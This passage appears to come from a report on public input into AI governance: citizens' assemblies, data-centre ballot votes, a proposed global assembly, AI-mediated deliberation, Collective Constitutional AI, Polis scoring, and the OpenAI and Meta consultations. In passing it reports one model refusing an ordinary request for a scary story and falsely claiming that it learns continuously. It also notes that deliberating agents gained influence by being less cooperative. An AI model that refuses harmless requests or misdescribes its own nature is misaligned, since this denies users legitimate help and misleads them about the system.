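Stratified selection can't correct for a difference that nobody measured. If 30% of non-graduates wanted to halt AI development and were twice as likely to volunteer as other non-graduates, they would make up about 46% of the non-graduate volunteers and take about 13 of the 28 seats, instead of their fair share of 8. The organiser could fix this by asking volunteers for their opinion of AI and choosing a panel whose answers match those in a good survey. Dropouts can also undo the balance. In Snohomish only 32 of the 40 came on the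 first day, and three more had left by the final vote.

### What the sponsors changed

The Snohomish members recommended that the county test new AI systems in pilot projects, tell residents when they are dealing with AI, and keep people responsible for decisions about rights and benefits, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*. Their one unanimous proposal was that the county should use AI only where it is the best tool for the problem.

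The county council had passed a resolution supporting the assembly in summer 2025. In a January 2026 editorial, *Help the county write rules for AI's robots*, HeraldNet expected the council to hold public hearings and then state which proposals it would carry out, which it wouldn't, and why. The assembly's members presented their report on 8 July, and the council recognised their work (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI*). Council members told KNKX that they would consider making the proposals law. New America's announcement of an event in November, with two of those council members as speakers, listed the assembly's achievements but mentioned no new law.

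Some members felt that the council had asked them too late. When they saw a list of the AI tools the county already used, one wondered aloud why the members were there. Another, Jessica Rhodes, complained that the facilitators were dismissive when people brought up the environmental effects of data centres. That same June, the council halted data-centre development for at least six months (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council approves emergency data center moratorium*). The council thus made a binding decision without the members on the AI question that some of them most wanted to discuss.

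Larger sponsors have promised even less. In November 2026, about 150 people from all 27 EU countries gave the European Commission 23 recommendations on democratic resilience, with AI as one topic among many. The Brussels Times reported that the Commission would use them to "inform" its work.

Taiwan has a more encouraging example. In March 2024 its digital ministry, then led by Audrey Tang, invited several hundred randomly selected citizens to discuss online what to do about scam advertisements, many of which used AI to imitate famous people. The citizens wanted platforms to verify advertisers and share liability for fraud. In July the legislature passed an anti-fraud law with similar rules. Fraud was already a political priority, so the citizens were not solely responsible for the law, but they had a sponsor who wanted to act and a question narrow enough to address through legislation.

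The Democracy Levels, a scale by Ovadya and colleagues, measure how much authority a sponsor hands over. All three of these assemblies were only advisory (Level 1). Snohomish would have reached Level 2 if its proposals had taken effect by default and the council could reject them only through a set procedure. Level 3 would have required the council to give up its veto, which an elected body may not be legally able to do.

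An AI company could use the same scale. At Level 2, it might agree to postpone a training run if an assembly asked it to, unless its board publicly overruled the assembly within 30 days. But the levels don't predict results, since Taiwan's citizens only advised and still got much of what they wanted.

### The votes on data centres

American voters have had more direct power over the data centres that AI runs in. On 3 November 2026 they voted against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure on the subject, as Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). CNBC counted 41 measures in 10 states. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

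These votes were binding, and far more people took part than could fit in an assembly. But voters had to answer a fixed question, with no shared time to study it or propose something better. The question was also about building in a particular place. Opponents mostly talked about utility bills, water and air pollution, and someone who votes against a data centre for those reasons may have no opinion on whether a company should train a larger model. The company can often build in another town. If enough towns refuse, companies will have less computing power, which may slow AI development even though voters weren't asked whether they wanted that.

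### A global assembly to set the pace

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, now Taiwan's cyber ambassador, want to ask the public directly how fast AI should be built. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) made an early case for this idea in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern the AI revolution*. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower progress in AI capabilities, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed. Landemore and Tang (2026) replied in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* that the companies can't simply agree to slow down, because the United States and China each fear that the other will take the lead. They proposed a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both the companies and national governments.

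Landemore and Tang think the AI race between the two countries is closer to a stag hunt than a prisoner's dilemma, and their argument depends on this. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, no matter what the other does. In a stag hunt, hunters can catch a stag only if they all hold their positions. Each would rather share the stag, but will leave to catch a hare if they expect someone else to leave.

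An example with made-up numbers shows why this matters. Suppose slowing down together is worth 4 to each country, racing together is worth 2, racing while the other slows down is worth 3, and slowing down alone is worth 0. If a country thinks its rival will slow down with probability *p*, it can expect 4*p* from slowing down and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, from racing. Slowing down is better if *p* is above two-thirds. Nobody has to force the countries to slow down, as long as each has enough evidence that the other will.

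Landemore and Tang say this requires verification and a witness that every side trusts. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let in independent evaluators, but the companies hire these evaluators and set the thresholds, so a rival government has little reason to trust the results. An assembly independent of both sides might be more credible.

However, if racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, the expected value of racing becomes 2 + 3*p*, which is higher than 4*p* for every *p*, so no witness can help. A government may well see the race this way if it expects a decisive advantage from winning or doesn't believe in the danger. Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026) reports that President Trump dismissed September's warnings as exaggerated, while China's foreign ministry complained of fearmongering and "vicious competition". Both may be bargaining positions, but they give little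 reason to think the race is a stag hunt.

The assembly would also need a mandate. If 100 seats matched the world's population, China would have about 17 and the United States about 4. The US government would be unlikely to let this group set the pace for American companies, and the Chinese government would be unlikely to let a foreign organiser recruit Chinese citizens who could speak freely. Independence from governments makes the assembly more trustworthy, but no government has given it any authority. Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026) suggests the United Nations as the natural convener. Preparations are at an early stage. Patel and Wilson's *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (2025) described a global assembly that organisers were setting up with climate as its first subject. The Citizens' Track on AI,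 a campaign to bring citizens into international AI governance, was still designing a toolkit for community assemblies in September 2026.

Lack of expertise is a smaller problem than it may seem. Jared Mead, a Snohomish council member, said the assembly's members probably knew more about AI than any of the council members who would vote on their proposals. Ordinary people can learn enough to say, for example, how much risk they would accept for faster medical research. They would have more trouble turning that into a limit on a training run, and AI companies hold much of the evidence they would need. Experts could draft several workable limits and explain the trade-offs of each, and the assembly could choose among them.

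Speed is harder to achieve. Snohomish took about a year to get from a council resolution to a report, for one county and in one language. Landemore accepts that a global assembly would take years and that there may not be time, so her August plan has three tiers. First, AI companies would use their chatbots to ask people around the world what they want from AI, and produce a draft statement within months. People would then discuss the draft with one another online. Third, local and national assemblies would meet, followed by a global one that could ratify, change or replace the earlier work. This plan would produce an answer sooner, but its quickest tier depends on the companies whose pace is in question.

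An assembly can also save time by deciding in advance. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that members set limits within which officials may act during an emergency, and review afterwards whether the officials acted legitimately. A standing assembly could also set limits on AI training, for instance by naming the test results that should stop a training run. But early decisions can be mistaken. *World citizen assembly about AI announcement*, on the same forum, imagines a world assembly on climate in the early 1970s, which might have concluded that air pollution was urgent and climate change could wait. Governments could then have cited that verdict for decades. An assembly on AI would therefore need a date for reconsidering its decisions.

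Enforcement is the weakest part of the proposal. Landemore compares the result of the August plan to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which has gained influence over decades. She argues that countries that refuse to take part would risk losing access to joint safety research and to favourable deals on chips and computing power. That might persuade a small country, but it is a much weaker threat to the United States, whose companies design most of the chips. A norm that takes decades to gain influence would also come too late to help decide how fast to develop AI over the next two years.

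A national government has better tools for acting on an assembly's decision. In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes that 100 Americans chosen by lot select three sets of rules for how models should behave, and that the federal government buy only models that follow one of them. Companies could refuse, but they would lose federal contracts. A government could also buy only models trained within limits set by an assembly. This wouldn't bind foreign developers, but it would give the assembly's decision immediate financial consequences.

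### The case against democratising AI

Some critics think the whole approach is mistaken. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, in *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2022), opposes the demand that more people take part in more decisions about AI. He gives five reasons:

- Most decisions about AI are not the kind that need public authorisation to be legitimate.
- Participation duplicates the work of existing institutions.
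- It uses a lot of time and money, which creates injustices of its own.
- The public can overlook moral problems or create new ones.
- Participation is the wrong remedy for the injustices that people hope it will correct.

He would rather make the agencies that carry out public decisions more democratic.

The first reason is convincing for ordinary products, since a company doesn't need an assembly to improve its spam filter. But the developers of the most powerful models say their work could endanger people who never use it, and imposing that kind of risk is much closer to what governments do. Landemore would answer the charge of duplication by saying that no government is moving fast enough or has the will to act alone. That is a fair description of 2026, but it also supports passing better legislation, which, unlike an advisory assembly, could bind developers.

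Payment, childcare and stratified selection make it less unfair to ask people for their time, but somebody who works every weekend still can't come. An 80% threshold reduces the risk of moral oversights by protecting a minority from some bad proposals, but it also lets a minority block a good one. The critique is strongest against holding assemblies on everything. It is compatible with holding a few on decisions that affect everyone, and a public agency of the kind Himmelreich wants to strengthen could organise them.

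### AI mediators and simulated participants

Assemblies usually have between 50 and 200 members, according to *Position* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026), a paper on using AI to support deliberation at scale. Adding members is expensive because each small group needs a facilitator and somebody has to read what everyone wrote. Software could do some of this work.

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) discusses the Habermas Machine, a system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age. One language model drafts possible group statements, for example 32 of them. A second model predicts how each person would rank them, and the system uses those rankings to run a simulated election. The members see the winning statements, vote and write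 criticisms, and the machine uses the criticisms to produce a new set. A round takes about 15 minutes.

In an experiment published in 2024, participants endorsed the machine's statements more than those of human mediators, and the groups ended less divided than they began. The machine at first weighted majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion, but gave the minority too much weight after the criticisms.

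The designers have to choose how to count the predicted preferences, and this choice can change the result. Suppose five people score two statements, each out of 7. Three give 7 to statement A and 5 to statement B. The other two give 1 to A and 5 to B. A wins a ranked election by three votes to two. B wins on average score, by 5 to 4.6, and also wins if the rule is to protect the least satisfied person. The machine uses rankings partly because people could exaggerate their scores to gain influence. An organiser should publish the rule beforehand, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a compromise came from the group or from the software.

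In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago went further and let AI agents deliberate in people's place. They first ran 1,000 discussions in which agents represented invented people and drafted rules for large groups of AI agents. Unlike in real assemblies, the agents agreed at the earliest possible moment every time, and the invented people were easily satisfied. The team therefore had to switch to a task with trade-offs, dividing a fixed budget among four priorities.

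They then ran 5,947 budget discussions to find out which agents had the most influence, measured by how closely the final budget matched what each agent's person had wanted. For example, if someone wanted to split the money 40/30/20/10 and the group settled on 25 each, 20 points of the budget would have moved and the match would be 80 out of 100. Agents got more of what their person wanted if they wrote longer messages, were less cooperative, asked for specific numbers or spoke later. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those running on any other model. So a participant who knows how to instruct an agent, or can choose a better one, could gain an advantage that stratified selection does not correct.

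Finally, 746 American adults tried three methods in random order: joining a discussion with four AI agents, sending an agent to represent them, and giving their opinions to a single AI system that wrote the policy. On a scale of 1 to 10, they rated their satisfaction at 7.6 for taking part directly, 6.9 for sending an agent and 6.1 for the single system. Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single system and direct participation, but in these head-to-head ratings agents closed only a little over half of it (0.8 of 1.5 points).

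The experiment did not include a discussion among several humans, so it can't show how agents compare with a citizens' assembly. It also measured how people felt about the process but did not measure whether the policy was good. One participant thought the agent had been "steamrolled", and 80% of participants were at least moderately worried about manipulation.

Enríquez and colleagues would let AI summarise, translate and moderate, but not make judgements for people. They argue that the benefits of deliberation, such as understanding opponents better, depend on humans doing the deliberating. Liz Barry and Joseph Gubbels make a similar objection to simulated citizens in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*. A simulation can help an organiser test a question before paying for an assembly, but simulated people can't change their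 minds after hearing from a neighbour, and they won't bear the consequences of the decision.

Landemore's first tier would have the same difficulty on a far larger scale. She cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared the values of 25 leading models with survey responses from people in 88 countries. The models often held more extreme values than the average respondent, and a few were more secular or individualist than any whole society. They also tended to reflect a narrower range of moral views than exists worldwide. She suggests having several models check one another's drafts, and reporting results by region so that disagreements stay visible. Both would help, but a few companies would still control all the models, and people would need a way to check that the final statement reflected what they had told the chatbot.

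## Asking the public how a model should behave

AI companies have been more willing to ask the public how a model should behave than whether to build it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have all asked the public about model behavior since 2023. Changing how a chatbot talks about politics costs a company much less than postponing a training run, and people who have used a chatbot usually already have opinions about it.

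### From opinions to training

An organiser first recruits a sample of the people whose views should count, as with a citizens' assembly. The organiser then asks them either for general statements, such as "the AI should not give advice", or for judgements on particular answers. People disagree, so the organiser needs a way to combine their responses. Somebody then turns the result into rules, and the developer trains a model on these rules and tests whether its behaviour has changed.

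When a developer trains a model on the preferences of human raters, the raters' values affect the model, but nobody writes them down. Anthropic's Constitutional AI instead starts from a written list of principles, called a constitution. A model writes two answers to a question, and a model then picks the one that better fits a principle, such as "Choose the response that is least threatening or aggressive". The developer trains the model on many of these choices.

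*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that ordinary people can understand and debate a constitution more easily than a large set of unexplained choices by paid raters. They can also contribute to one more easily, because a sentence someone types into a website can become a training rule with only small changes in wording.

### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked the public how a model should behave. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) write that the resulting model was, to their knowledge, the first language model fine-tuned on principles from the public.

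Huang and colleagues recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region, but the survey company's tools did not let them match race. They invited only people who had recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and had also read news about it, because pilots without this filter attracted a lot of spam. They assumed the filter would do little harm, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by then. But the filter required more than having heard of ChatGPT, so the sample probably left out many people who would be affected by AI but took little interest in it.

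Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The team supplied 21 statements as examples of useful ones, and asked everyone to vote on at least 30 before writing any. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The team then removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything it considered irrelevant, which left 275. It removed a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, because a chatbot had no way to report anything. Many AI agents now can, so that statement would be harder to dismiss today.

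Software sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted and scored each statement by its support in both groups. The team still had to choose a cutoff score. Anthropic's existing constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the team took the highest-scoring public statements until it also had 95. It merged similar statements by hand and reworded them as instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The resulting constitution had 75 rules.

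About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's rules put more emphasis on objectivity, balanced information and access for people with disabilities, and they more often described what the AI should do than what it should avoid. Anthropic's rules, some of which came from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, covered things the public's did not, such as avoiding the impression of medical expertise and giving answers suitable for children.

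Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitution. They used the same data, settings and random seed (the number that fixes the chance elements of training) for both.

| Test | Model with the public's rules | Model with Anthropic's rules |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge questions (MMLU) | 72.3% correct | 72.4% correct |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% correct | 85.2% correct |
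| Helpfulness, rated by people (Elo points) | 6 ± 9.1 | 8 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, rated by people (Elo points) | 0 ± 8.9 | 22 ± 8.9 |

The Elo system, which comes from chess, turns raters' choices between models into scores. A gap of 22 points means that raters would choose the higher-scoring model about 53% of the time, so most users would not notice the difference in harmlessness, although it was barely statistically significant.

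The clearest difference was in social bias. BBQ tests for this with questions that the model can't answer from the information provided, to see whether it relies on stereotypes instead. The public model was less biased in all nine categories, and it improved most on disability, which fits the public's interest in accessibility. But Huang and colleagues report on only one model for each constitution, so some of the difference could be a quirk of a single training run.

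Another test measured how closely each model's answers to opinion polls matched those of Americans. The public model did worse by 2 to 3 percentage points for every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. People had asked for an impartial model, and Huang and colleagues think it did worse because it more often declined to give an opinion.

The public's rules worked well for some questions and badly for others. When someone asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model with Anthropic's rules said it had no view, while the public model said the landings were real and explained the evidence. But the public model also refused to tell a scary story about death, apparently because one of its rules was to choose the response that is "least scary". The people who voted for that rule were probably worried about an AI frightening its users and had not thought about requests for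 scary stories. Another rule favoured answers that indicate "learning from mistakes and improvement". When someone asked the public model whether it could learn new things, it claimed to be learning continuously and getting smarter with more data. The model with Anthropic's rules correctly said that its training had fixed what it knew.

Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure how closely a model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025), a later paper on writing and testing constitutions, noted that researchers had still not studied how closely models trained this way follow specific principles. The experiment therefore showed that public rules can change a model without making it less capable, but not that the model did what the public wanted.

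The research had a small effect on Anthropic's products. When the company released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from the research, respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution.

### How Polis scores a statement

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that the collective process is a kind of majority rule, because the principles that most participants chose would govern everyone. The designers of Polis tried to prevent this. Taiwan has used the platform to help make national policy on ride-sharing, where a majority vote could have let one side overrule the other.

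Polis first places everyone on a two-dimensional map, where people who vote alike are close together, and then looks for clusters. These clusters are the opinion groups. For each group, it estimates the chance that a random member would agree with a statement, and then it multiplies the estimates:

score = (1 + agreements in group 1) / (2 + votes in group 1) × (1 + agreements in group 2) / (2 + votes in group 2) × …

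The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains that the extra 1 and 2 give a statement with no votes an estimate of 50% and stop a single early vote from producing an estimate of 0% or 100%.

Suppose there are two groups, with 100 and 50 people, and everybody votes on two statements.

| | Agree in the group of 100 | Agree in the group of 50 | Total support | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
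| Statement A | 80 | 20 | 100 of 150 (67%) | 81/102 × 21/52 ≈ 0.32 |
| Statement B | 60 | 32 | 92 of 150 (61%) | 61/102 × 33/52 ≈ 0.38 |

More people support A, but B scores higher because a majority of both groups supports it. A small group united against a statement can keep its score low even if everyone else supports it.

The Anthropic experiment used a cut-off of 0.723. With two groups, a statement needs about 85% support in each to reach that score. This probably explains why some of the 75 rules are vague. They include choosing the response that "has the most good qualities" and the one that is "most acceptable", which hardly anyone could oppose. Participants also voted on whether an AI should put the common good before individual rights, or individual liberty before collective welfare. Neither statement reached the cut-off. The method is good at finding what people agree on, but developers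 need more help with the questions that divide them.

The score also depends on how the software groups people, as the Computational Democracy Project itself warns. If the software had split the same 150 people into two groups of 75, with each statement's supporters spread evenly between them, statement A would have scored 0.44 and statement B 0.37. A would then have won without anyone changing their vote.

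*The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) criticises this reliance on a single division into groups, because it protects a minority only if the software recognises that minority as a group. Suppose that disabled people make up 10% of each of two clusters, because on most subjects they vote like everyone else. If they all reject a statement that everyone else accepts, it still scores about 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, easily enough to be selected.

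Blair and colleagues also compare Polis with Remesh, a platform that the United Nations has used for peacebuilding in Libya. Both platforms are said to find common ground, but they measure it differently. Remesh usually starts from groups that the organiser has named in advance, and it scores a statement by its support in the group that supports it least. In one of their examples, 60 people support a statement, out of a group of 70 and a group of 30. If 60% of each group supports it, Polis gives it 0.36 (ignoring the extra 1 and 2). If all 30 people in the small group support it but only 30 of the 70 in the large one, Polis gives it 0.43. Polis therefore scores the statement higher when most of the large group doesn't support it, while Remesh scores it higher when support is even.

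Their own solution is to treat every other statement as a possible dividing line. They score a statement by measuring its support among people who agreed with another statement and among those who disagreed with it, then averaging the results across all the other statements. In their tests, this held up much better than Polis's method when many votes were missing, which is normal because nobody votes on everything. The average participant in the Anthropic experiment voted on at most about one in seven of the 275 statements.

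Tessler and colleagues, who study AI mediation, point out that voting on separate statements may miss the reasons behind people's views. Somebody who disagrees with "the AI should not give advice" might want it to give medical advice but not legal advice. Polis records only the disagreement, and no formula can recover that distinction if people never had a chance to express it.

### OpenAI's rankings

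OpenAI's main study asked about particular answers instead of general principles. In 2023 the company had given ten teams $100,000 each to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI, without promising to adopt their results. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025) reports that a pilot with about 1,000 people influenced some edits to the Model Spec, the document that describes how the company's models should behave.

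A larger exercise followed in August. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where the best response was a matter of opinion. For every prompt, they ranked four possible answers and explained their ranking. They did not have to read the Model Spec. OpenAI had one of its models, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Spec.

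People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is hard to interpret. If OpenAI counted agreement on pairs of answers, a model that ranked them at random would score 50%. The company also acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences had probably influenced how the model interpreted the Spec. The model's rankings could therefore have matched people's preferences even where the Spec gives no clear answer. In that case the study would partly measure how well the model predicts what people like.

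OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into proposals. In one, a model looked for patterns, suggested a change to the Spec, and tested whether the new wording brought the rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote the proposals, and a model checked them against the reasons people had given. The researcher noticed that people would want a chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed, but a researcher can't read the responses of a million people.

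Both methods must infer a general rule from a particular judgement, and many rules can fit the same judgement. Suppose most people prefer a chatbot answer that names a likely illness and recommends seeing a doctor over one that refuses to discuss symptoms. They might want the chatbot to answer all medical questions, or to answer only when it also recommends a doctor, or they might just dislike refusals. Under these different rules, the chatbot would respond differently to someone who asks about the maximum dose of a painkiller. OpenAI could have asked the participants which rule they meant, but it did not check its final proposals with them.

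OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reported that OpenAI updated its guidelines on political content. The company did not adopt proposals to allow erotica for adults or political content tailored to particular audiences. It also said that it would be less willing to change rules near the top of the Spec's hierarchy, which take priority over requests from users and outside developers, so the public has the least influence over those rules.

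### Meta's weekend forums

Participants in OpenAI's study worked alone, whereas Meta gives people a weekend to talk to one another. It uses deliberative polling, which Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab runs. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla et al., 2024) describes the forum of October 2023. Participants considered 38 proposals about chatbots, each with arguments for and against. They met in small groups by video, on a platform that managed the queue of speakers and encouraged quiet people to talk, and then asked experts questions. They completed the same survey before and after the forum.

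A control group completed both surveys but did not take part in the discussions. If support for a proposal rises by 9 points among participants and 2 points in the control group, the researchers attribute the 7-point difference to the discussions. Having a control group is an advantage over the other programmes, but the comparison isn't perfect. Only 39% of the people invited to the forum took part, while 74% of the control group completed the second survey, so the participants may have been keener from the start.

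Over the weekend, the share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose from 66% to 75% in Spain and from 50% to 54% in the United States. This may be because they learned more about AI, but an AI company was paying for the event, so independent checks on the briefing materials are important. An advisory committee vetted the materials in 2023.

Meta has since held another forum of its own and joined one with Cohere, DoorDash, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal. The main findings below come from Meta and from two announcements by Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* and *People Shaping AI*.

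| Forum | Participants | What they favoured |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023, on chatbots | 1,545 in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States | Chatbots that use past conversations, as long as users know |
| October 2024, on AI agents | 887 in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey | Agents that remember users, suit the local culture and respond to emotional cues |
| November 2025, on AI agents, with six companies | 503 in India and the United States | Agents for low-risk tasks; user approval before agents complete riskier ones; agents that ask about cultural norms instead of guessing |

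It is hard to tell what these forums changed. Meta says in *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*, updated in March 2026, that the first one guided features such as user notifications, informed its strategy on chatbot memory, and helped a team choose a more neutral default for AI agents. A product team might well have done all this anyway. Meta's most specific example follows a 2022 forum on bullying in virtual reality. Meta then gave the people who build its virtual worlds a tool called mute assist, which automatically detects speech in public spaces, and it says the forum played a direct role.

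Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* lists what participants wanted but names no product that changed as a result. Stanford said more companies would join another forum in 2026. This expansion would be more significant if it included Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, none of which took part in 2025.

### Choices that can decide the result

An organiser can change the outcome without altering any votes, for example by choosing a different sample. About a third of the participants in OpenAI's study lived in the United States, which has about 4% of the world's people. Suppose 75% of Americans and 40% of everyone else want a chatbot to discuss some subject freely. Support would be 52% in a sample like OpenAI's, but 41% in one that matched the world's population. OpenAI also required participants to read English, which excludes most of the world's people and probably favours those with more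 education.

Meta chose the four countries for its 2023 forum, and all four have many Meta users. Views varied by country. By the end of the weekend, most Spanish participants thought chatbots would make people feel less lonely, but only 39% of Germans did. A company that wanted support for an AI companion would therefore get a different answer in Spain than in Germany. Chang and colleagues sensibly treat the four countries as separate deliberations.

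The organiser also frames the questions. Meta picks the topics of its forums, and OpenAI picked the prompts. Anthropic's participants could write their own statements, but the team gave them 21 examples to start with, seven of which came from Anthropic's constitution. Huang and colleagues doubt that the examples affected the result much, since they were a small part of the final 275 statements. Yet at least nine of the 75 rules repeat one of the examples in whole or in part. People might have suggested some of these anyway, such as a rule against racist remarks, but they are less likely to have thought of a chatbot rule against endorsing "torture, slavery, or cruelty".

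People can also approve two rules that conflict. One rule in the public constitution favours the response most likely to go along with a conversation "without filter", and another favours the response that least encourages unlawful acts. Both sound fine separately, but if a user asks how to pick a neighbour's lock, the model can't follow both. Participants had no chance to say which rule matters more, and Huang and colleagues accept that they left such conflicts to the model. OpenAI's participants had a similar problem, because they judged each answer without weighing one principle against another. Meta's forums did better, since they presented every proposal with its disadvantages.

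Someone then has to translate the public's answers into rules. Earlier research reviewed in *C3AI* found that a few general principles can make a model fairly harmless, but that specific principles are better for steering the details of its behaviour. The public usually supplies general principles, so the developer fills in the details.

After training, the developer could fairly easily check the result with the participants. It could show them answers from the old and new models, without saying which was which, and ask which came closer to what they had meant. They would quickly have noticed that the ghost story was missing, and could have said whether they minded.

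### Why companies keep the last word

In all of these programmes, the company decides which results to act on. OpenAI gives the fullest reasons for its choices. It says its participants judged individual answers, so they couldn't see what would happen if millions of people used the same feature. One tailored political message may be harmless, but a system that writes a different one for every voter could manipulate an election. The company also considers whether its models can reliably tell what a user intends, and whether a change is practical. It admits that its sample was small and that it needs more deliberation and expert advice before making more consequential changes.

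Huang and colleagues are similarly cautious. They avoid claiming that their participants expressed the will of the American public, and they warn against using their method for decisions it wasn't designed for, such as how a company should be governed. Meta says it asks about basic values because the technology changes quickly, and it expects to apply the answers to many products over several years.

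These are good reasons not to let a quick consultation of 1,000 people decide a model's rules. A company also has to answer to courts and regulators if a rule causes harm, whoever suggested it. But most of the reasons concern flaws in the consultation, which the company designed and could improve. If participants didn't consider mass manipulation, OpenAI could explain the danger to a second group, let its members question experts who disagree, and ask again. If they still wanted the feature, OpenAI would need a better reason to refuse than that the public hadn't considered the danger.

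Commercial interest makes an unlimited veto harder to defend. The forums found support for chatbots that remember their users, which is also useful to a company that wants people to keep coming back. Outsiders cannot tell whether Meta would have followed the public as readily if people had asked for chatbots that forget everything. A consultation is really tested when people ask for something that costs the company money, and none of these programmes has reported a clear case of this.

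Rose, who worked on the forums at Meta, writes that companies and governments saw many of the early experiments as "nice to have" and easily kept them apart from their main decisions. He suggests a "People's Constitutional AI Council" that could exercise oversight as well as give input. Such a council would need to see how models perform in tests, and the company would have to promise it more than the purely advisory role these programmes gave the public.

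Even without a council, a company can make its refusals easier to challenge. OpenAI published the participants' responses and named the proposals it had turned down, so critics can see and dispute its decisions. Meta's accounts of its 2023 and 2025 forums describe how the results informed its work but don't list any participant requests that it refused.

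## Choosing what to publish and under which licence

After training a model, a developer has to decide which parts of its work to publish and choose a licence, which sets out what other people may do with those parts. These choices are separate. A developer that publishes everything but forbids a long list of uses would probably call its model open, and so would one that publishes only the weights and lets anybody do anything with them.

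### What each part lets outsiders do

| Part | What outsiders can do with it | What they still can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Run the model on their own machines, fine-tune it and study its inner workings | Find out what the developer trained it on |
| Inference code, which runs the model | Run the model the way the developer did | Train a new version |
| Training code | See how the developer trained the model, and use the same method on other data | Rebuild the original without its data |
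| Training data | Search for personal information, bias and leaked test questions | Retrain a large model without a lot of computing power |
| A description of the data | Collect similar data | Check that the description is accurate |
| Evaluations | Repeat the developer's tests, if it publishes the questions and code as well as the scores | Learn about risks that the tests didn't cover |
| Documentation | Learn the model's intended uses and known weaknesses | Verify the developer's claims |

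The weights matter most for both use and misuse. A hospital that has them can run the model on its own computers and keep patients' data there. Tse and colleagues point out that some safety research is impossible without the weights. The other parts mostly help people check or repeat the developer's work.

A developer can have good reasons to hold something back. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) lists privacy, consent, intellectual property, competition and the risk of misuse. Outsiders often can't tell which of these was decisive.

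### From fully closed to fully open

Solaiman arranged the ways of releasing a system along a gradient with six levels:

1. **Fully closed.** Only the developer can use the system, and outsiders may not know it exists.
2. **Gradual or staged.** The developer releases the system in steps and studies the risks between them.
3. **Hosted.** People use it through an app or website that runs on the developer's machines.
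4. **API.** Researchers can test it more thoroughly than through an app, but the developer can still monitor users and cut them off.
5. **Downloadable.** Anyone with access can copy the weights, but the developer withholds other parts, such as the training data.
6. **Fully open.** People can download every part.

The more open a release is, the more easily outsiders can audit the system and the harder it is for the developer to control it. Unlike the other levels, the second describes a route along the gradient instead of a point on it. A developer can also limit access to approved people at levels 3 to 5. This works poorly for downloads, since one approved user can pass copies to everyone else. In 2022 Stability AI planned to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages, but the weights leaked 12 days after the company opened the hosted version.

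### GPT-2 in four steps

The best-known staged release is OpenAI's 2019 release of GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It could continue a short prompt for several fairly coherent paragraphs. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI warned that people could use it to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate spam and abuse.

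In February the company published a paper and the smallest of the model's four versions, which had 124 million parameters. It withheld the largest, with 1.5 billion, along with the dataset and the training code. It expected some researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped the delay would give everyone time to discuss what to publish. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November.

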